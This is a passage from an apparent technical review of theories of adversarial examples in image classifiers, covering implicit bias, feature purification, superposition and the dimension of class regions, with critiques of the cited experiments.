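The theorem's conditions are strict, though. With 3,072 dimensions and perpendicular cluster centres, it covers at most nine clusters if the inputs are at a distance of about 1 from their centres. If that distance is about 55, the same as the distance from the centres to the origin, the theorem does not apply to any number of clusters. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for far more clusters than the theorem covers.

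### Dense mixtures in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, had earlier found a similar effect in data built from many features, few of which occur together. Each input is a sum of about k features out of d, plus noise, and the label depends on which features are present and with what sign. They proved that after ordinary training, many hidden units have weights of roughly this form:

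wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ ± M_{j′}

Mⱼ is a single feature, and the sum runs over all the others, with signs that match their effect on the label. Allen-Zhu and Li call this sum a dense mixture.

Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 25, ignoring constant factors. An ordinary input of length 1 contains 25 features of strength 0.2, and the mixture adds only about 0.0025 to the unit's response. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture adds 0.025, ten times as much, although it is only a tenth as long as the input. The units share much the same mixture, so their responses shift together.

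Each gradient step moves a unit's weights towards whatever correlates with the label on the inputs that activate it. The sum of all the features always correlates a little, so the mixture builds up. It barely affects the network's output on ordinary inputs, so minimising the ordinary loss doesn't remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the fragility remains even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights, so it isn't a result of overfitting. In their analysis, even a network that starts with pure features picks up the mixture if ordinary training continues.

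Adversarial training removes the mixture, because perturbations along it now raise the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this takes only a small change to the weights, and they call it feature purification. In their account, adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features instead of learning new ones or discarding old ones.

The proven gap between the two kinds of training is narrow. Ordinarily trained models fail against perturbations of length 1/k^(0.5+10c), while adversarially trained models withstand perturbations of length 1/k^(0.5+c), where c is a small constant. If c were 0.001 and k were 1,000, the second length would be only 6% greater than the first.

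Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, also analysed how ordinary and adversarial training change what a network learns. In their data, robust features are stronger and non-robust features are denser, much as in Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used this distinction in an experiment whose result looks more like discarding than purifying. He trained a small model to compress and reconstruct 100 features, of which 30 were strong and 70 weak. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. But the setup made this result almost inevitable, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length. At one of the settings he tested, the budget is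 about 1.3, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. The model also had no labels to predict, so the experiment is a poor test of what happens in a classifier.

### A different activation function

If the training algorithm were the whole cause, changing the network's units shouldn't help. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clusters and the gradient training but replaced the ReLU with

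max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger p suppresses a unit's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. In the 100-cluster example, rescaled so that the centres have length 1, the attack moves an input by 0.01 along each of the other centres. A unit aligned with one of those centres outputs 0.01 with p = 1 but only one millionth with p = 3, so even a hundred such responses have a negligible effect.

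The change also affects what the units learn. When the starting weights are tiny, each unit first turns towards a weighted sum of the training examples, with each example weighted in proportion to cosᵖ⁻¹ of its angle to the unit. With p = 1, all the examples that activate the unit count equally, so the unit turns towards the average of a whole class. With p = 3, an example with a cosine of 0.6 counts four times as much as one with 0.3, and the unit tends to turn towards the nearest cluster.

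Min and Vidal proved that a classifier built from class averages fails at a perturbation of about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. A classifier built from separate clusters, with p of at least 2, withstands perturbations of up to nearly 0.71 however many clusters there are.

Min and Vidal conjectured, but did not prove, that training reaches these two classifiers. They proved part of what happens in the early phase of training, for a training set that contains only the cluster centres. They then trained networks on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 1 the units learned the two class averages, and with p = 3 they learned all ten centres. The conjecture may since have been proved. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper entitled "Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs",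 and Min and Vidal used that kind of data.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent turns ordinary ReLU hidden units into averages of cluster centres. They also argued that more detailed supervision can make the network more robust.

### Tests outside the theorems

Vardi and colleagues tested their prediction on much larger training sets than their theorem allows. They gave random labels to random inputs with up to d = 1,000 values, and used as many as d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600. For such data the theorem covers only about √d examples, or 32. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the lowest in the training set, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the answer for all of these. Networks with 100 hidden units were about as fragile as networks with 8,000. This is good evidence that the size limit comes from the proof. But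 a network can only memorise random labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fragility remains when there is a real pattern to learn.

Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, where each digit forms a natural cluster, using ordinary starting weights and the Adam optimiser. Networks with a larger p were more robust against a version of PGD from AutoAttack, and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the units didn't learn individual digits, so the theory predicted the benefit without correctly describing its cause. Robustness also improved on the usual ten-digit task, which has no hidden clusters. An activation that flattens small responses could just be hiding the gradient from the attacker, as happened when Brendel and Bethge trained networks like Nayebi and Ganguli's. Min and Vidal reduced that risk by trying several types of attack on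 the ten-digit task.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained much deeper networks. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 had 93.9% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Adversarial training at 8/255 raised robust accuracy to 45.7% when it started from random weights and to 46.0% when it started from the ordinarily trained weights. To look for purification, they froze the lower layers of an adversarially trained network and retrained the upper layers, first in the ordinary way and then adversarially. Ordinary training left no robust accuracy, even though the lower layers were robust. Adversarial training then restored robust accuracy, while most units in the examined layers kept roughly the same weights.

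They stopped that last stage as soon as accuracy had recovered, because longer training might have changed the weights too much. The experiment therefore shows that a small change can be enough, but not that adversarial training normally makes only small changes.

The cluster theorems fit photographs less well. If they applied directly to pixels, the perturbation would be the average image of one class minus that of the other. Tanay and Griffin saw such a pattern with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, but the perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs look like noise. Nearly perpendicular clusters may better describe the features inside a network. Min and Vidal also tested this on features that a ResNet-152 had extracted from photographs of objects, and a larger p again increased robustness.

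In 2022 Vardi and colleagues left open the questions of deeper networks and other optimisers. The theorems above still cover only two-layer networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studies the implicit bias of Adam and of stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small batches of data. Min and Vidal's MNIST results suggest that switching to Adam isn't enough to make a ReLU network as robust as one with the changed activation.

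### Why the algorithm can't be the only cause

Ilyas and colleagues edited training images to make a robust dataset, and ordinary training on it produced a much more robust network than ordinary training on the original images. The training algorithm alone therefore cannot explain adversarial examples.

The theorems are consistent with this, because the same implicit bias can be harmless on other data. With two clusters instead of 100, one from each class, adding up the centres gives a boundary halfway between them. An attacker then has to move an input by 39.2, the largest distance any classifier could require. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise attribute fragility to gradient descent together with the structure of the data, and note that on some simple datasets ordinary training finds the most robust classifier possible.

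The implicit bias explanation also overlaps with the non-robust features account. In Frei and colleagues' setting, the sum of the centres predicts the label of almost every new input, but a small perturbation can reverse the prediction, so the sum is a useful, non-robust feature. A highly accurate classifier must use such features in Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, whereas in Frei and colleagues' setting a robust classifier is just as accurate and gradient descent still learns a fragile one.

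## Interference between features in superposition

In Frei and colleagues' clusters and in Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures, an attacker succeeds by changing many features slightly at once. This works only if the features affect one another inside the network. Superposition gives a reason they would, because a network that represents more features than it has dimensions can't give them all orthogonal directions.

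### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two hidden units and represents each feature as an arrow of length 1 in the plane. Two arrows can be at right angles, so the network can read the strength of either feature without interference from the other. A third arrow has to overlap with at least one of them, meaning that their dot product isn't zero. If the three arrows are 120° apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5.

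When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the layer reads 1 for it and −0.5 for the other two. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the result is exactly right. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the layer reads only 0.5 for each. The arrangement works well when features are sparse, meaning that most inputs contain few of them, but badly when features often occur together.

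With more dimensions, a layer can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 900 others, and an ordinary input contains nine of those at strength 1. Their effects on the target partly cancel and typically come to about 0.3. The network can almost always filter this out by subtracting 0.5 before the ReLU.

An attacker can instead change all 900 features by 0.01, each in whichever direction raises the target. The false signal is 900 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.9, which leaves 0.4 after the subtraction even though the target is absent. The whole change has a length of 0.3, a tenth of the input's length.

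In a real network, the attacker controls only the pixels and has to find changes to them that produce these nudges. Gorton and Lewis argue that the attacker can exploit overlaps at every layer, so the errors accumulate.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths x and then reconstructs it:

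h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the version that later papers use, x has 100 features and h has 20 hidden units. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the entries of WᵀW measure how much these directions overlap. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can also change the output for the first feature by changing the other features.

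Superposition is easy to measure here as the number of represented features per dimension. A feature's column of W has length about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖², is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by the number of hidden units gives the measure. If the network represents all 100 features, the measure is 5. Gorton and Lewis print the formula with the number of features as the divisor, which would give 1 in this case and is presumably a misprint.

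Researchers control superposition by changing how sparse the features are. In a small example with five features and two hidden units, Elhage and colleagues found that the network represented only two features when all were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, grouped into two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

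"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) attacked small networks with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length. Gradient attacks often failed on very sparse inputs because most ReLUs were at zero, so the paper calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix, and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper noted that unlimited training data might not help, since superposition is still the best way for the network to fit sparse data.

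Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and pointed to Ilyas and colleagues' work as a convincing explanation that doesn't require superposition. They briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length.

### From toy models to ResNet18

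Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, investigated the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks on data of varying sparsity and attacked them with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise to avoid dead ReLUs. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The dip makes sense because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has little interference to combine.

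Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attack.

Adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks. Networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones trained at the same sparsity. In the pair examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network. Many of the robust networks resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

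Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate a layer's activations using a few of them at a time. They applied these to ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks of different sizes. (The layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, belong to the larger ResNet-50, so their description contains an error.) With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and said they could think of no other explanation.

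Adversarial training can make a network's activations easier to reconstruct without reducing the overlap between its features. The training makes the network ignore fragile detail, and activations that carry less detail are easier to reconstruct.

They also counted how many dictionary features were active in an ordinary network on clean and attacked images:

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
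| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The jump under PGD in the last stage is consistent with attacks working by changing many features slightly at once. But an autoencoder trained on clean images may activate more features on any unfamiliar input, and the experiment had no control with images that were equally unusual but not adversarial.

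Gorton and Lewis also used superposition to explain each of the six phenomena on their list. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested several of these explanations, including the one for transfer:

| Phenomenon | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | An attacker can reach any feature through those that overlap with it |
| Perturbations look like noise | They nudge many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target |
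| Adversarial examples transfer | Correlations in the data lead networks to arrange their features in similar ways |
| Adversarial training is costly and lowers accuracy | With less superposition, the same network represents fewer features |
| Robust networks are easier to interpret | Single units can stand for single features |
| Networks learn from wrongly labelled adversarial examples | The perturbations contain combinations of useful features |

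All six explain results that were already known. The experiments are better evidence, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to change superposition in a real network. They can show that making ResNet18 robust changes a proxy for superposition, but they cannot show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust, or how much of its vulnerability to adversarial examples superposition causes.

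### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could check the true answer after every attack. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the network must name the class with the most total evidence. A linear layer compresses the input to m hidden units, and a second computes the class scores. If m is smaller than k, the class directions must overlap.

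The best L2 attack from class s to class t is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where Wₑ is the first layer and w is the direction along which the second layer reads a class. If all the directions are at right angles, the attack changes only the evidence for s and t. If they overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to the overlap. PGD found almost the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the formula, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units, compared with 0 for random directions.

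This agreement is weak evidence for superposition. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows that gradient, so the match would be as good without superposition.

The transfer experiment is more informative because Stevinson and colleagues changed only the correlations in the data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a cyclic pattern linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Correlations in the data are therefore a cause of transfer that researchers can manipulate, at least in a toy network, and they may help explain why transfer between real networks is so uneven.

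When superposition was removed by giving the network as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two hidden units, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Part of that fall comes from the number of classes, since a network with five classes and five hidden units had a robust accuracy of 92.0%.

They then inserted a bottleneck before the last layer of image classifiers, mostly vision transformers. For each attack, they measured how far the perturbation moved each class's score and compared this with the overlaps in the last layer, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-unit bottleneck and 0.16 with ten units. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. An attack that turns a truck into a car may therefore also raise the "ship" score and lower the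 "horse" score, because of where those classes lie in the bottleneck. Some of this correlation is again built in, since every class score has to pass through the bottleneck, and two units allow few ways to move from one class to another.

One control experiment by Stevinson and colleagues counts against superposition as the main cause of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 2/255, the transformers' accuracy under attack was 11.5% with a two-unit bottleneck and 13.8% with ten units, one for each class. Because clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range, Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the fragility. But the experiment also shows that giving the classes enough room in the last layer made the network hardly any more robust. Overlaps in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure, could still be responsible.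 Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

If superposition causes adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on networks of several sizes. They measured each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and calculated the number of effective features:

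F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Ten equally active features give F = 10, and a rarely active feature adds very little to F. Superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

Adversarial training up to doubled the number of effective features, F, in networks trained on two classes of handwritten digits or clothing, but reduced it by up to 60% with ten classes. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues concluded that networks with spare capacity become more robust by adding features, while those without it have to drop some.

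This may be compatible with the ImageNet result, since a ResNet18 has little spare capacity for a thousand classes, but it refutes the claim that robustness always requires less superposition. F is a limited measure because it counts features without measuring how harmfully they overlap, and it depends on the autoencoder's settings. The training budgets ran from 0.1 to 0.3. If those are L∞ limits on pixel values, even the smallest is three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

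Elimadi proposed that the reduction occurs because adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. As the previous section described, his adversarially trained toy networks dropped exactly the 70 features he had built to be non-robust. His code draws all 100 features from the same distribution, then multiplies 30 of them by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The features differ only in size, so size must determine which ones the network drops.

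The network does better to ignore the 70 weak features. Keeping them leaves it open to attack, and ignoring them barely increases the squared error it minimises, because together they make up only 70 × 0.2² / (30 × 6² + 70 × 0.2²), or 0.26%, of the total squared size of the inputs.

Another of Elimadi's experiments undermines his explanation. When all 100 features had the same size, adversarial training still made the network drop more of them than ordinary training did. No feature in that data was less robust than any other, so adversarial training can have this effect without a separate class of non-robust features.

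He also reports that the dropped features interfere more with the rest, but his printed formula doesn't measure interference between features. It uses WWᵀ, which for a 20 × 100 matrix W is a 20 × 20 table comparing hidden units. The overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. His description refers to the columns of W, so he may have calculated the right quantity and printed the wrong one. Even if he did, he counts a feature as dropped when its column is shorter than 0.01, and he rescales the columns before comparing them. His result for a dropped feature therefore reflects the direction of a column that the network hardly uses.

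### Deep, narrow networks

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that adversarial examples are mostly features and not bugs. His main evidence was Ilyas and colleagues' wrongly labelled datasets. He added that Nakkiran needed an extra term in the loss to produce adversarial examples without useful features, which suggests that ordinary attacks usually find useful features.

Casper saw the toy-model results as only a correlation, since a network that has to learn more features also gives an attacker more to exploit. He also objected that multiplying a network's weights by a constant can raise its features per dimension without changing its answers. According to one reply, this doesn't apply to the toy model, because the model uses the same weight matrix W to compress and to reconstruct, so rescaling W changes the output and the loss.

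Casper's main argument was about the shape of networks. If narrow layers have more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of similar size and performance. He said that *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) had found the opposite. Davies saw no reason to accept the premise, because two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition. He also asked how the non-robust features account would explain the result. Casper answered that if a thin layer and a wide layer have to carry the same amount of information, the thin one must carry more per neuron.

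That answer is reasonable for a single layer, but the experiments are a poor test of it. Huang and colleagues compared networks that needed the same amount of computation but could differ in parameter count and accuracy. They described each network by the number of blocks and the width multipliers of its three stages, and calculated the share of the total that came from depth. Robust accuracy rose until this share reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly, so making networks narrower beyond that point reduced their robustness. They also trained every network adversarially, which may change the amount of superposition. The result is weak evidence against superposition and no evidence for non-robust features, since the non-robust features account implies nothing about depth.

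### A rival account or another level of description?

If a network's internal measure of "fur", including any false signals, helps predict the label but an attacker can reverse it through interference, it is a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Superposition is therefore one way for a feature to become non-robust in this sense. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network represents it.

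The two accounts differ over what the perturbations contain. If a network happened to store wheels and brickwork close to "cat", an attack could produce a false "cat" by slightly activating both. The network's "cat" feature would then resemble Goh's contaminated feature, which combines a useful robust part with a fragile part that predicts nothing. A second network trained on such images, labelled "cat", would learn that wheels indicate cats and would do badly on real photographs. But networks trained on D_det did far better than chance on real photographs, so many of the patterns in those perturbations must be real evidence for the target class. Accidental overlaps fit Nakkiran's examples better, since those barely transfer.

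Superposition could also account for D_det if networks stored features close together when they provide evidence for the same class. The evidence is mixed. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, features that often occur together end up at right angles, so the interference would be between largely unrelated features. But in their image classifiers, similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" lay closer together. If features inside a network are arranged the same way, superposition describes how the network stores and combines non-robust features, and the two accounts are compatible.

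Testing a network with enough room to represent every feature separately would help show whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. If it is, ordinary training should make the network robust, but if the fragile patterns are in the data, the network should remain fragile. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory also predicts fragility, because in their analysis gradient descent mixes features together even when the network could keep them separate. Researchers have run this test only in toy models, where the data contain no fragile patterns.

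## The region of input space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues study a network's input space, whereas superposition is a theory about the inside of the network. They ask which of all possible images a network would confidently call a cat, and find that for ordinary networks these images vary in almost every dimension of the space. They argue that a region this spread out passes close to every other image, so any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently calls a cat.

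They call the region the network's perceptual manifold for a class c:

{ x in [0,1]^D with p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here D is the number of pixel values, and p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for input x. The region can include noise and other images that no person would call a cat.

### How they measured it

Salvatore and colleagues sampled the region in three steps:

1. Start with pure noise, choosing every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
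2. Follow the gradient that raises the probability of class c, and clip any value that leaves the allowed range.
3. Stop at the first image whose probability exceeds 0.9.

They collected up to a million samples and estimated their dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4. The two-nearest-neighbours estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, a fraction μ^(−d) of the samples have a ratio above μ, so the two distances become almost equal as d grows. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the high values are lower bounds.

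| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio: region / photographs | Two nearest neighbours: region / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 3,060 / 10 | at least 500 / 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | 250 / 10 | 150 / 24 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 2,650 / 10 | at least 412 / 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 / 20 | at least 3,450 / 45 |
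| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 / 20 | not measured |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so the region for a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom" contains every image that scores at least 0.6 for it. When Salvatore and colleagues used a meaningless string of letters as the prompt, the region had about the same dimension, and the samples for both kinds of prompt looked like noise. The threshold is so strict that most ordinary photographs lie outside the region for their own description. A photograph of a cat, for example, typically scores only about 0.3 for "an image of a cat".

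Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there, and they call this "exponential misalignment".

### From dimension to distance

They used a simple model to connect dimension with fragility. Suppose the region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred on a random point in the cube of all possible images. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

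(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each dimension. In the D − d dimensions where the ellipsoid has no width, the whole difference counts. In the other d dimensions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge does.

With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance from a random point to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is about 509, close to the 512 between two random points. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the reported value is about 50, although the formula gives about 11. Even a squared distance of 11 means a distance of 3.3, nearly twice the length of the largest change that the usual L∞ budget allows.

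The drop also depends on the size of the ellipsoid. A ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as a single point. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii that roughly match their estimate of the real region's volume, and this choice accounts for much of the drop.

Volume, rather than dimension, could explain the closeness. Only one class can have a probability above 0.9, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube. The concentration theorems imply that a region of that volume, whatever its shape, lies within about 0.5 of at least half of all noise images. But nobody has measured the regions' volume directly, and photographs aren't spread evenly over the cube as noise is.

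### Two predictions on 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues derived two predictions: that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions, and that lower-dimensional regions are further from an image of random noise. They tested both on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rose, the average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from noise to the region rose from near zero to about 600. The distances were slightly shorter when the search started from photographs of other classes, but they correlated strongly with the distances from noise. Both trends also appeared in tests on nine ImageNet classes.

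For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples for horse, dog and deer also became recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80. Salvatore and colleagues call these cases "sparks of alignment". *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) had already turned photographs into recognisable examples of other classes by raising a robust network's class scores.

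Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

### Their case against the other explanations

Salvatore and colleagues argue against the linearity hypothesis by citing PGD's advantage over one-step attacks, which is good evidence that the loss is curved. Their arguments against non-robust features are weaker. They object that accepting such features means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision, but this doesn't bear on whether networks use the features. They also argue that robust networks compress the whole region instead of ignoring particular features, but a network that stopped responding to thousands of fragile patterns could show the same compression, so the two accounts are compatible.

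They agree with earlier theories that high dimension causes adversarial examples, but argue that the dimension of the region the network assigns to a class matters more than that of the images or the input space. They give two reasons: the region's dimension correlates with robustness, and training can change it. Input dimension seems to matter too. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples became easier to make as the resolution of the same images increased.

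The theory also doesn't explain transfer. Even if the "cat" regions of two networks both pass close to a photograph of a dog, the shortest paths from the photograph into those regions could point in completely different directions. The theory doesn't explain why a second network can learn to recognise real photographs from wrongly labelled adversarial examples, either.

### Is the dimension independent of the fragility?

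The samples start as noise, and the search stops at the first confident image. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to noise produces a confident "cat", the samples are still almost pure noise. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is D. With N samples, the expected estimate is slightly lower:

D / (1 + D/N)

For a million noise images, this gives about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. Salvatore and colleagues measured about 3,060 and just over 130,000 for ordinary networks. Their other measurements also point to noise. The samples contain coarse and fine detail at equal strength, as white noise does, and their variance in most directions is around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of the starting noise.

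A short search gives this result whatever the region looks like. Even if every noise image moved by 0.5 along the same line, the participation ratio would fall by only about 1%. The starting images matter just as much. If the search for "cat" started from photographs of dogs, an ordinary network would need only tiny changes. The samples would still look like dogs, and their participation ratio would be roughly 10, the same as for photographs. The same region would then appear to have 10 dimensions instead of 3,060.

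The second prediction is a weak test because distance and dimension come from the same searches, and a short search guarantees a high dimension. The first prediction is only a somewhat better test, because robust training makes a network's outputs harder to change, which usually lengthens the search.

But a long search doesn't guarantee a low dimension. The samples from a robust network could have spread along thousands of directions, but in the most robust networks they spread along only a few hundred. This is evidence about what robust training does to a network, even if it doesn't show why ordinary networks are fragile.

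Confidence also complicates the measurement. Robust networks typically classify photographs correctly with only 60% to 70% confidence, so reaching a threshold of 0.9 requires a longer search. Multiplying a network's output scores by a constant above 1 would raise its confidence without changing its answers or its true robust accuracy. The search would then stop earlier, and the measured dimension would probably rise. Comparing networks at the same average confidence would remove this problem.

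One of the 18 networks is hard to reconcile with the theory. It has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, but its "frog" region has a participation ratio of 3,016, close to that of an ordinary network. If this region passed within the attack budget of every photograph, an attacker could make the network classify any photograph as a frog, and robust accuracy would be far lower. Evidently, a region can be close to noise without being equally close to photographs.

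### Other evidence about regions far from photographs

Two of the same researchers had measured nearly the same kind of region four years earlier, in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). The team took random flat slices through training images and searched each slice for an image that the network would assign to another class with at least 50% probability. If d is the smallest number of slice dimensions at which the search succeeds, the region has about 3,072 − d dimensions. All ten regions of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had more than 3,000 dimensions.

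But in that study, dimension rose with the amount of training data and the width of the network, and networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and 15 other kinds of image corruption. These corruptions aren't attacks, so both results can be true. The corruption results still count against any general rule that a higher-dimensional region makes a network more fragile. Salvatore and colleagues don't discuss this conflict.

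Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust ImageNet networks on pictures far from ordinary photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust networks confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures that targeted it, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

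The networks' average had to be 50%, because each person's choice agreed with exactly one of the two networks. Individual networks could have scored well above or below that, but none of the four did much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they hadn't used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, and more robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often. This supports Salvatore and colleagues' claim that robust networks' class regions still differ from people's. It also suggests that making a network robust near photographs does little to constrain how it classifies other inputs.

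### Changing the region directly

Salvatore and colleagues compared networks that other people had trained, so they couldn't separate cause from correlation. Two earlier studies come closer to doing so because they trained networks to be unsure about images outside the known classes, but neither measured dimension.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained networks to have low confidence on blurred noise and on the highest-confidence image they could find near each blurred noise image. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on attacked noise fell from 100% to 11%, while test error hardly changed. Salvatore and colleagues' search starts from unblurred noise, so these results don't show whether the confident region near its starting points also shrank. Average confidence on attacked test photographs,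 at about three times the usual L∞ limit, fell only from 100% to 63%, and lower confidence doesn't by itself make the answers correct.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used real images from outside the classes instead of noise:

| Data and budget | Ordinary training | Low confidence around other images | Adversarial training |
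|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.0% | 52.7% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 30.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L2 3.5 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 47.7% |

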